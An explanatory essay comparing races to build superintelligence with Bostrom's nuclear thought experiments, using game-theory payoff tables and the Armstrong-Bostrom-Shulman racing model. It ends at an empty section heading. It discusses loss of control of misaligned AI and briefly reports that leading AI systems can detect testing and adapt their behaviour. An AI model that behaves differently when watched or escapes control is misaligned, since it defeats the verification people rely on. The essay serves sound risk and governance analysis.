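# Races for decisive advantage as a reason to deploy unverified AI

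## Vulnerable worlds, decisive advantage and unverified AI

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world by then governs and polices itself far better than it does today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and sorted the possible dangers into four types.

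One type of vulnerability comes from technologies that give governments or other powerful actors a reason to do something that could devastate civilisation. Bostrom's model case is a nuclear first strike that the attacker expects to survive. A race to build advanced AI may fit the same description. Some writers think that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that this prospect could set off intense competition between the United States and China. A government or company that believes the winner could dominate the world may deploy a system before anyone has good evidence that it is safe.

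### The hypothesis and its four types

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have mostly been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and once drawn it could not be put back. Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the urn holds a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

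The words "by default" refer to what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which is roughly the world as it is now and has three features. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law. Capacity for global governance is also limited, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake. Finally, there are many actors with diverse motives. Many of them act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

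Bostrom also defines devastation, as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well short of human extinction but far outside modern experience. As a share of population, the death toll would be more than double that of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression.

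The four types differ in how the devastation comes about:

- Type-0: a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who use it in good faith devastate civilisation by accident.
- Type-1: a technology makes mass destruction so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about.
- Type-2a: powerful actors are able to cause civilisation-devastating harm and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, have incentives to use that ability.
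- Type-2b: a great many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation, as it would if global warming were several times worse than it is.

A Type-1 danger depends on people with very unusual values, whereas a Type-2 danger arises when incentives would lead a wide range of what Bostrom calls "normally motivated actors" to take the harmful course, for reasons such as money, status or security. He observes that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear strike would be no great cause for alarm if only one in a million such actors would choose to do so, but would be alarming if ordinary motives favoured launching.

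The harm in a Type-2a case can be a risk externality, which is a chance of harm that an actor imposes on others without their consent. Bostrom mentions in a note that a race to develop machine superintelligence could produce one.

### The safe first strike

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945. The Soviet Union then tested its own bomb, and the two built up arsenals that peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Scholars disagree about how close the rivals came to using them. President Kennedy later estimated the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller held that the probability was very low throughout.

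Nuclear strategists widely credit second-strike forces with making the standoff more stable. Enough of these weapons would survive an enemy's attack to destroy the attacker. Bostrom notes that before the two sides had them, American war plans leaned much more towards striking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had reasonably secure second-strike forces, and neither could expect to gain by attacking.

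The stability depended on physical facts about the weapons. Missile submarines helped most, because planners thought it practically impossible to find and sink them all at once. The United States also kept bombers constantly in the air for a time, which was expensive and raised the risk of an accidental or unauthorised attack. Hardened missile silos could guarantee retaliation if a country built enough of them, but an arsenal that large would also threaten the other side with a first strike. Road-mobile launchers are harder to hit than silos, but the Soviet Union added them only in 1985.

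Bostrom then imagines that some technology made submarines easy to track. He also imagines that warheads were more fragile, so one explosion destroyed others over a much larger area, and that missile launches were very hard to detect, so a country could not fire back before the missiles arrived. Neither side could then count on being able to retaliate. The side that struck first would come through relatively unscathed, and the other would be destroyed. In a crisis, each government would know that both had reason to strike first, and that the other knew this too. Mutual fear could be enough to start a war that neither wanted.

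The winner would be only relatively safe, since fallout and a worldwide depression would hurt it too. Cold War planners largely ignored the possibility of a nuclear winter. But the argument only requires leaders to believe they would survive, because they act on their beliefs.

Ambition, as well as fear, could motivate a first strike. Bostrom writes that in the real world, the main attraction of striking first is that it removes the danger of being struck. He also imagines a world in which a nuclear attack would bring large economic gains, so a government might launch one even if it felt secure.

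Parts of this story are more realistic than they may seem. Bostrom cites a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period of the Cold War when the Americans knew where every Soviet submarine was. In 1990 the two superpowers issued a joint statement on strategic stability that aimed to remove incentives for a first strike by giving priority to weapons that could survive one (Katzke and Futerman 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). Some analysts now worry that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues report this worry but also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts it. He argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick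 to launch.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In the nuclear story, the first mover wins outright. The corresponding idea in writing about AI is the decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more strictly, as being able to counter effectively every move opponents could make.

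Most leads fall far short of a decisive advantage. A company that releases a better model some months before its competitors may take many of their customers, and an army with better software may win battles it would otherwise have lost. In both cases, the rivals remain in business or in power and can try to catch up. These gains are first-mover advantages, which include anything an actor gains by deploying first, whether or not it is decisive.

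Even overwhelming superiority may not be decisive. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the examples of Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was the stronger party by every measure but failed to get the political outcome it fought for. The four-year American nuclear monopoly is harder to classify. The United States did not use it to take control of the world, and Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on a chapter of Bostrom's book, attributes this to human considerations that might not restrain a dominant AI system. The monopoly could be read as a decisive advantage that the United States declined to use, or as a lead that was never large enough to be decisive.

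The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may be much harder to achieve than the threat of destruction, because the dominant actor may have to be safe from attack both now and later. Several states today could destroy much of the world without being able to dominate it.

People who urge their country to win an AI race seldom use Bostrom's term. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner of a decisive economic and military advantage. Mateusz treats both as other names for Bostrom's idea. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the usual account of how AI would produce such an advantage, in which sufficiently advanced systems make possible new weapons and other technologies that transform both attack and defence.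 Katzke and Futerman argue that a military advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it undermines that state's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. An AI lead of that kind would therefore remove the same protection that Bostrom removes in his thought experiment.

### Alignment, verification and deployment

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend. A misaligned system may be highly capable but pursue other goals. If a very capable system turned out to have the wrong goals, people might be unable to correct or stop it, a situation researchers call loss of control.

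Verification means gathering good evidence that a system is aligned and will stay aligned, including in situations its developers have not tried. (In arms control, the word means checking whether a state is keeping to a treaty, which is a separate problem.) An unverified system may be aligned, but those who deploy it do not yet know whether it is.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as a kind of tax on capability, because checking what a system can do and introducing it in stages reduce the risk but slow the developer down. The delay may matter little to a developer with no serious competitor, but one that expects a rival to finish next month could lose the race because of it.

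Deploying an AI system means putting it to use, even if the developer never sells it or shows it to anyone. A company deploys a new model when it uses the model for its own coding and research, and a government could do the same inside a secret project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that a national project aiming at superintelligence would, by default, use AI to automate the development of better AI, and then of the technologies that confer a decisive advantage. The most consequential deployment might then happen well before anyone outside the project heard of the system.

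How much harm a deployed system could do depends partly on what its operators let it do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control. Misalignment or a malfunction could then trigger one. A system that runs a laboratory's computers and writes its successor's training code has many more opportunities to cause a loss of control than one that only answers questions in a closed test.

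An unverified AI is a system that its developer deploys, publicly or privately, before having good evidence that the system pursues the intended goals and will keep pursuing them.

### Three small games

Arguments about races often use ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who each have a favourite coffee shop but would rather be together than apart. In the table, whose numbers are illustrative, Ana prefers the first shop and Ben prefers the second. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

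| | Ben goes to the first shop | Ben goes to the second shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes to the first shop | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Ana goes to the second shop | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

There are two equilibria, one at each shop. If both friends are at the first shop, Ben stays even though he prefers the second, because going there alone would reduce his payoff from 2 to 1. The concept of equilibrium identifies which outcomes are stable but does not predict which of them will occur, and a stable outcome can be bad for everybody.

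The best-known bad one comes from the prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, a prosecutor offers two prisoners a deal that makes confessing better for each of them whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent. The same structure can describe two states, A and B, choosing between racing and restraint. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
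| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Only the order of the payoffs matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) ranks them from best to worst as temptation (racing alone), reward (mutual restraint), punishment (mutual racing) and the "sucker" payoff (restraint alone). A promise to hold back does not help by itself, because each side gains by breaking it.

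If the reward is larger than the temptation, the game becomes a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. The name "stag hunt" comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could leave to catch a hare alone.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best to hold back if B holds back, and to race if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both states prefer the first. Doubt about each other could still lead them to race. If the numbers measure how much each outcome is worth, A should hold back whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If the value of mutual restraint rises from 4 to 10, A should hold back even when it thinks the chance of B's restraint is only a little over one in eight. As Katzke and Futerman note, the more the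 two sides stand to lose from a race, the less trust they need to avoid one.

The two motives in Bostrom's nuclear story each change a payoff in these tables. Hope of winning outright raises the payoff for racing while the other side holds back, and a large enough increase turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of a rival's victory lowers the payoff for holding back while the other side races, which can push two states into a race even when neither would want to start one. An unverified system might also escape control and harm everyone, including the winner, which counts against acting on either motive. Does the hope of a decisive strategic advantage, or the fear that a rival will gain one, give normally motivated actors a reason to deploy AI before verifying it?

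## How an AI race compares with a safe first strike

Bostrom uses a second nuclear example to argue that an AI race should be treated as a Type-2a vulnerability. In this example, the danger comes from testing a bomb, and no country attacks another.

### Castle Bravissimo

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, realised that a nuclear explosion would create temperatures never before seen on Earth. He worried that the heat could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered further calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed this. Even so, the report Oppenheimer commissioned ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation.

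Nine years later, American scientists got a different calculation badly wrong. They expected the Castle Bravo test of an early lithium-based hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons, with a likely maximum of 8, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that only one of lithium's two main isotopes would contribute to the reaction, but the other contributed more. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

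Bostrom combines the two episodes in his thought experiment "Castle Bravissimo". In it, a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere and physicists can overlook this as easily as they overlooked the second isotope, so the 1945 test would have ended human history.

He then supposes that careful calculations had put the chance of ignition at 1 per cent, and that ten more years of study would have settled whether it could happen. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted all of humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project, and that a 1 per cent risk of destroying the world might not stop Hitler. They might have tested the bomb anyway, to make a Nazi nuclear monopoly less likely.

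Igniting the atmosphere would have been an accident, but Bostrom says that this version still fits Type-2a because the project's leaders had an incentive to go ahead despite the risk. The harm is a risk externality, because people all over the world would have borne the 1 per cent risk without agreeing to it.

A note in the paper applies the same reasoning to superintelligence. Bostrom writes that, in unfavourable circumstances, competition could leave the leading developer to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to a developer willing to take greater risks.

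### The leader's choice in numbers

The note cites *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), whose model includes a simple scale for comparing these options. A developer values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. A developer with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

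The figures in this example are invented. The leader has no hostility towards its rival. It thinks its own system, if launched now, has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and it puts the risk from its rival's system at 30 per cent. If both sides delayed and finished their safety work, the risk would fall to 2 per cent.

| What happens | Chance of disaster | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
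| The leader launches now | 20% | 0.80 |
| The leader waits and the rival launches | 30% | 0.70 |
| Both delay | 2% | 0.98 |

The leader would most like both sides to delay, but it can't bring that about alone. If it expects the rival to launch anyway, it must choose between 0.80 and 0.70, so it launches. It then takes ten times the risk of a coordinated delay because it thinks its own system is less dangerous than the rival's, even though it has no hostility towards the rival and no interest in winning for its own sake.

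Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this motive the "saviour premium" and calculates it by multiplying the loss from a catastrophe by the difference between the two developers' chances of avoiding one. In the example, the loss is 1 and the difference is 0.10, which accounts for the whole gap between 0.80 and 0.70. The premium grows with the loss, so a developer that thinks itself safer than its rivals has more reason to launch first when it expects a catastrophe to be worse.

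The leader's fear also has to be realistic. A rival that had no enmity and accepted these estimates would not want to launch first, because it would value its own launch at 0.70 and the leader's at 0.80. It would prefer its own, riskier launch only if its enmity were above 0.125. But the two developers may disagree about the estimates. If each put its own risk at 20 per cent and the other's at 30, both would want to launch first, though at least one of them would be wrong about the risks.

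Enmity makes the leader willing to accept far more risk. If the rival's launch carries a 30 per cent risk, the leader prefers to launch as long as its own risk is below 0.3 + 0.7e, where e is its enmity.

| Leader's enmity | Value to the leader if the rival launches | Highest risk the leader will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.525 | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 65% |
| 0.75 | 0.175 | 82.5% |
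| 1 | 0 | Anything short of certain disaster |

People have reasoned in the way the bottom rows describe before, absurd as those rows may look. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Officials could accept that much risk without being near the bottom of the table, since a leader with no enmity in this example accepts a risk of up to 30 per cent.

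The leader's choice also depends on how much it trusts the rival to wait. With no enmity, the example is a trust dilemma, and the leader should wait if it thinks the rival is more than about 36 per cent likely to wait too. With an enmity of 0.5, that threshold rises to 71 per cent.

Both figures assume that the leader would still finish first after a delay. If the delay instead gave the rival an even chance of overtaking, a leader with an enmity of 0.5 would value the delay at only about 0.74. Launching immediately would be worth 0.80, so the leader would launch even if it trusted the rival completely. An agreement to delay might therefore have to cover who benefits from the finished system as well as when anyone may launch it.

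### The cases side by side

The table compares Bostrom's two nuclear examples with the launch of an unverified AI.

| | Safe first strike | Castle Bravissimo | Launch of an unverified AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Mainly the country under attack | Everyone | Potentially everyone |
| Role of the harm | The means of winning | An unwanted side effect | An unwanted side effect |
| Chance of devastation | Close to certain after a strike | 1 per cent | Unknown and disputed |
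| Fate of the actor | Survives relatively unscathed | Dies with everyone else | Shares in the disaster |
| Prize | An end to the threat of attack | A bomb before Germany has one | Possibly a decisive strategic advantage, as well as new wealth and technology |
| Beliefs behind the choice | We would survive, and the enemy may strike | Germany is close and would accept the risk | The lead matters, and a rival is close and may be less careful |
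| Who can do it | Two superpowers, or a few states | Wartime governments with a bomb project | A few states and companies |

An AI race is closer to Castle Bravissimo than to a safe first strike, mainly because the actor is exposed to the danger. A government that launches a safe first strike expects the other side to suffer nearly all the harm. But if a developer loses control of a superintelligent system, the developer and its country are in danger too. Katzke and Futerman therefore treat loss of control as a threat to the racing state's national security.

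Tan argues that this exposure would not restrain developers, even though the fear of retaliation restrained the superpowers. In a nuclear standoff with secure second-strike forces, a country that waits survives, so the harm from a nuclear war counts only against attacking. In an AI race, a developer that waits will still suffer if its rival's system goes wrong. The harm from a disaster then counts equally against launching and waiting, so it gives the developer no reason to prefer either.

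Tan works out how large the prize must be before a player prefers to go first. Let *I* be the cost of the project, *D* the cost of a disaster to each player, and *π* the chance of success. In the nuclear standoff, success means destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. In the AI race, success means that the system is aligned, and the winner takes the whole prize. The thresholds are:

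- Nuclear standoff: (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*
- AI race: *I* / *π*

Suppose the project costs 10 and has an 80 per cent chance of success, and a disaster causes a loss of 100. The prize must exceed 37.5 to justify a nuclear strike but only 12.5 to justify launching an AI. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000, the nuclear threshold rises to 262.5 and the AI threshold stays at 12.5.

This contrast depends on what happens to a player that waits. Tan's nuclear case is the real Cold War, in which waiting preserved the peace. In Bostrom's safe first strike, neither side can count on retaliating, so if one country waits, the other may destroy it. In this respect, an AI race is more like the safe first strike than the Cold War.

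Tan's result also requires that a developer's restraint does nothing to reduce the chance of disaster. If the rival would respond by slowing down too, waiting would make everyone safer, and the harm from a disaster would then count against launching. A leader that assumes the rival will launch may miss this possibility.

Castle Bravissimo also differs from an AI race. Physics determines whether a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere, so American and German tests of similar bombs would have carried the same risk. The Manhattan Project's leaders could not have argued that their own test was safer. Their reason for going ahead would have been enmity, which was easy to justify when the rival was Nazi Germany. The safety of an AI system, however, depends partly on how its developer builds and tests it. The leader in Bostrom's note can therefore have a reason to launch if it believes its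 own system is safer, even if it would be content for its rival to succeed.

Delay would also be less certain to help in an AI race. In Bostrom's example, ten years of study settle the question for every country, but nobody knows how long it would take to verify a superintelligent system, or whether more testing would be enough. Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes adapt their behaviour. Good results for one system may also be weak evidence about a successor that works differently. The 2 per cent risk assumed after a delay in the worked example is therefore optimistic.

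Experts disagree about how large the risk is now. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also cite a review of the evidence from the same year by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. A developer could therefore find an expert to support almost any figure it chose for the first row of the worked example.

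A nuclear first strike is attractive mainly because it removes a threat, whereas advanced AI could bring enormous benefits. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. The prospect of such benefits makes the AI race resemble Bostrom's variant of the nuclear story in which the attacker gains from conquest. But the winner of an AI race could share the benefits of safe AI with the losers, while a country that has suffered a nuclear attack has little left to gain from the attacker's success. Sharing would make a rival's victory less frightening and so reduce enmity.

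In all three cases, the choice depends on beliefs that can be wrong. In Castle Bravissimo, the Americans fear that Hitler would ignore a small risk of destroying the world. But Bostrom mentions an account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, which suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler. The possibility may have made Hitler less enthusiastic about the bomb. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but they kept working after Germany's defeat removed the project's original justification.

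A developer in an AI race has to judge how close its rival is, how careful the rival is and how much a lead is worth. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are often inaccurate. They also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-associated actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race. China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, they add, so an American developer could bring about the competition it fears.

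More actors may be able to launch a dangerous AI than could launch a nuclear first strike. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Only some of these programmes could ever launch a dangerous system, but even a few can create what Bostrom and others call the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor decides for everyone. If each of two developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of launching too early, the chance that at least one does is 19 per cent. With ten developers, it is 65 per cent.

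### Does the AI race belong in Type-2a?

The worked example meets Bostrom's definition of Type-2a if a superintelligent system could escape control and devastate civilisation, since the leader has both the ability to cause such harm and an incentive to risk it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) also uses the label "Type 2a" for unsafe development races, but as part of its own, unrelated typology. There are three reasons to hesitate before classifying the example as Bostrom's Type-2a.

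One difference is the size of the risk. The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns capabilities that make devastation "extremely likely", and a risk of 1 or even 20 per cent is too low to count. Bostrom's definition of Type-2a has no such threshold, and he applies the category to Castle Bravissimo, where the risk is 1 per cent. An AI race could therefore create a probabilistic Type-2a vulnerability without showing that the hypothesis is true.

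Repeated AI launches could close the gap. If each launch carried an independent 20 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 49 per cent after three launches and 91 per cent after eleven. At 1 per cent each, the chance would reach 90 per cent after about 230 launches. The risks might not be independent, though, since later developers could copy methods that had worked.

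The number of launches also depends on how large an advantage the first success brings. If it gives its developer a decisive strategic advantage, the winner can stop everyone else, and the world takes the risk only once or a few times. If the advantage is smaller, other developers will keep launching their own systems and the risks will add up, but each developer has less to gain by going first. So the assumption of a decisive advantage gives developers the strongest reason to race, but it also limits the number of launches. For a single launch to make disaster "extremely likely", the race would have to push the risk far above 20 per cent.

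Bostrom writes that the actors in a Type-2a case are typically states, "perhaps alongside a few especially powerful non-state actors". A company that could launch a superintelligent system would have the ability that the definition requires, but unlike a state, it is subject to a government. Two companies in the same country may be unable to trust each other, but their government could order both to wait without an international agreement.

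This solution works only if the government is willing to use it, and foreign competition gives it a reason not to. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. A race between companies fits Type-2a best when it is tied to a race between countries in this way. If a government could safely restrain its companies but doesn't, the failure is in domestic politics, and fixing it would not require better global governance.

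The last reason for doubt comes from Bostrom's own test for telling Type-2a from Type-0. He asks what the key actors would do if they were adequately coordinated. In a Type-0 case, they would still go ahead because they believed the benefits outweighed the costs, and through bad luck they would turn out to be wrong. If only fear of a rival kept them from waiting, the disaster would come from a failure to coordinate, and the case belongs in Type-2a.

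By this test, the amount of risk developers would accept without rivals matters a great deal. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests they might accept quite a lot. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

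In many of the cases Bostrom models, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, rather than launch at the first opportunity, according to the paper's abstract as quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). A race might rule out the pause even among developers who agreed with the rest of the plan.

Haggstrom, who knows Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, calls the conclusion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accelerationist. He notes that Bostrom still believes superintelligence could cause human extinction but thinks the potential gains outweigh even a fairly large risk of disaster. In a preface to the forum version, Bostrom says he has left out other important factors that anyone choosing the best overall timeline would need to include. He had planned to analyse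 the timing that would minimise existential risk as well, but set this aside for later work. Someone who gives great weight to future generations could accept his calculations and still want a much longer delay.

Coordinated developers might thus accept some risk, but less than competing ones. Tan makes a similar comparison by imagining a planner who decides for both players and counts both players' losses from a disaster. With the same figures as before (a project cost of 10, an 80 per cent chance of success and a loss of 100 for each player in a disaster), the planner launches only if the prize exceeds 62.5. A developer with no rival, counting only its own losses, would launch above 37.5, and racing developers launch above 12.5. If the prize is worth 30, only competition can explain the launch, and a disaster would fall under Type-2a. If the prize is worth 100, the planner would launch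 too.

That second case doesn't fit neatly into Type-0 either. Bostrom's definition of Type-0 refers to a hidden risk, whereas these developers know about the danger and accept it. Disaster could follow even if they judged the odds correctly.

The worked example combines the two. Suppose the developers would accept the 2 per cent risk that remains after a coordinated delay. The leader takes a 20 per cent risk by launching now, so the developers would have accepted 2 percentage points of it anyway, and the other 18 come from the failure to coordinate. A race can therefore be a Type-2a vulnerability even if some danger would remain without it, as long as competition adds enough to the risk.

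### Global governance as a solution

For a Type-2a vulnerability, Bostrom doubts that voluntary caution by a single actor would help much. In the worked example, a leader that waits alone exchanges a 20 per cent risk for a 30 per cent one. Bostrom is more hopeful about friendlier relations between states, and writes that the safe first strike would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Friendliness would help less in an AI race, because a leader with no enmity may still launch its AI if it believes that its rival is careless. The two sides would also need to trust each other's competence, and sharing safety methods could help build that trust.

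Bostrom's main remedy is effective global governance, which he says would make the solution "trivial" because all states could be prohibited from using the technology destructively. A global authority could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and carry out inspections as intrusive as necessary to ensure that nobody built new ones. It could also keep some weapons to defend against a country that broke the rules. He lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that might one day call for such a solution.

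The word "trivial" applies only once an authority exists that can enforce its decisions on the most powerful states. Bostrom does not expect one to appear quickly, noting that the superpowers achieved only limited nuclear disarmament after decades of effort, although both accepted that the threat was real. Negotiating an agreement and building the institutions to enforce it could easily take longer than the time between the first clear warning and the first dangerous launch.

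An authority for AI would also have to know what to prohibit. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack as a destructive use of the technology, but a developer that launches an unverified AI may sincerely expect it to be safe. The authority would need to set an acceptable level of risk and measure risk reliably. It would also have to find the projects. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware, which would make inspection much harder.

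Bostrom adds that, for his hypothesis, the authority need not be an international institution. It could be a single superpower that became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. A country with a decisive strategic advantage from AI might be that dominant, and could then forbid further dangerous launches. But it would first have to launch its own system, and if it was racing, it might have launched before verifying that the system was safe.

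## The view that a race makes early deployment rational

The leader in the worked example above could decide only whether to launch, not how risky its system was. Real developers also choose how much risk to take, for instance by deciding how long to test a system and how much computing power to devote to safety research. Researchers have built mathematical models of this choice since 2013. In many of them, developers who all want a safe outcome still have good reason to skimp on precautions, which slow them down and make them more likely to lose the race.

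### A race in which teams choose their own safety

The enmity scale comes from the best-known of these models, which Armstrong and colleagues released as a technical report in 2013 and published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

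Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, for a score of 0.2. A weaker team with a capability of 0.5 can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.2, for a score of 0.3. The chance of disaster is then 80 per cent instead of 40.

The number *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest possible team that takes every precaution by taking none itself. If *μ* is 10, differences in capability usually decide the race, and skipping precautions seldom helps.

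A team with an enmity of *e* values a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The Nash equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other.

In the first case, no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position of AI developers, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the expected gain, *εse*/*μ*, equals the expected loss, *ε*/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

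If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams take more precautions. They are likely to win anyway, so they have more to lose and less to gain from extra risk. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The stronger team always wins, and when *μ* is 1 its capability averages two-thirds. Its safety level therefore averages one-third, and the chance of disaster is two-thirds.

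When every team's capability is public, capability affects the winner's safety only through the gap, *Δ*, between the two strongest teams. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* is *Δ*/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With an enmity, *e*, of 1 and a lead, *Δ*, of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.1, and it launches with a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

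| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*) |
| Their own capability | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) |
| Every team's capability | *Δ*/*e* | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) |

Safety cannot exceed 1, so these formulas apply only for some values of *μ*. If teams know nothing, the chance of disaster is zero when *μ* is at least *en*. If they know their own capability, the chance is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) when *μ* is at least *en* − *e* + 1. If they know everything, the last term drops out when *μ* is below *e*.

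The next table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. Extra teams increase it, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, with an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. This happens because only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

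### Why information can be dangerous

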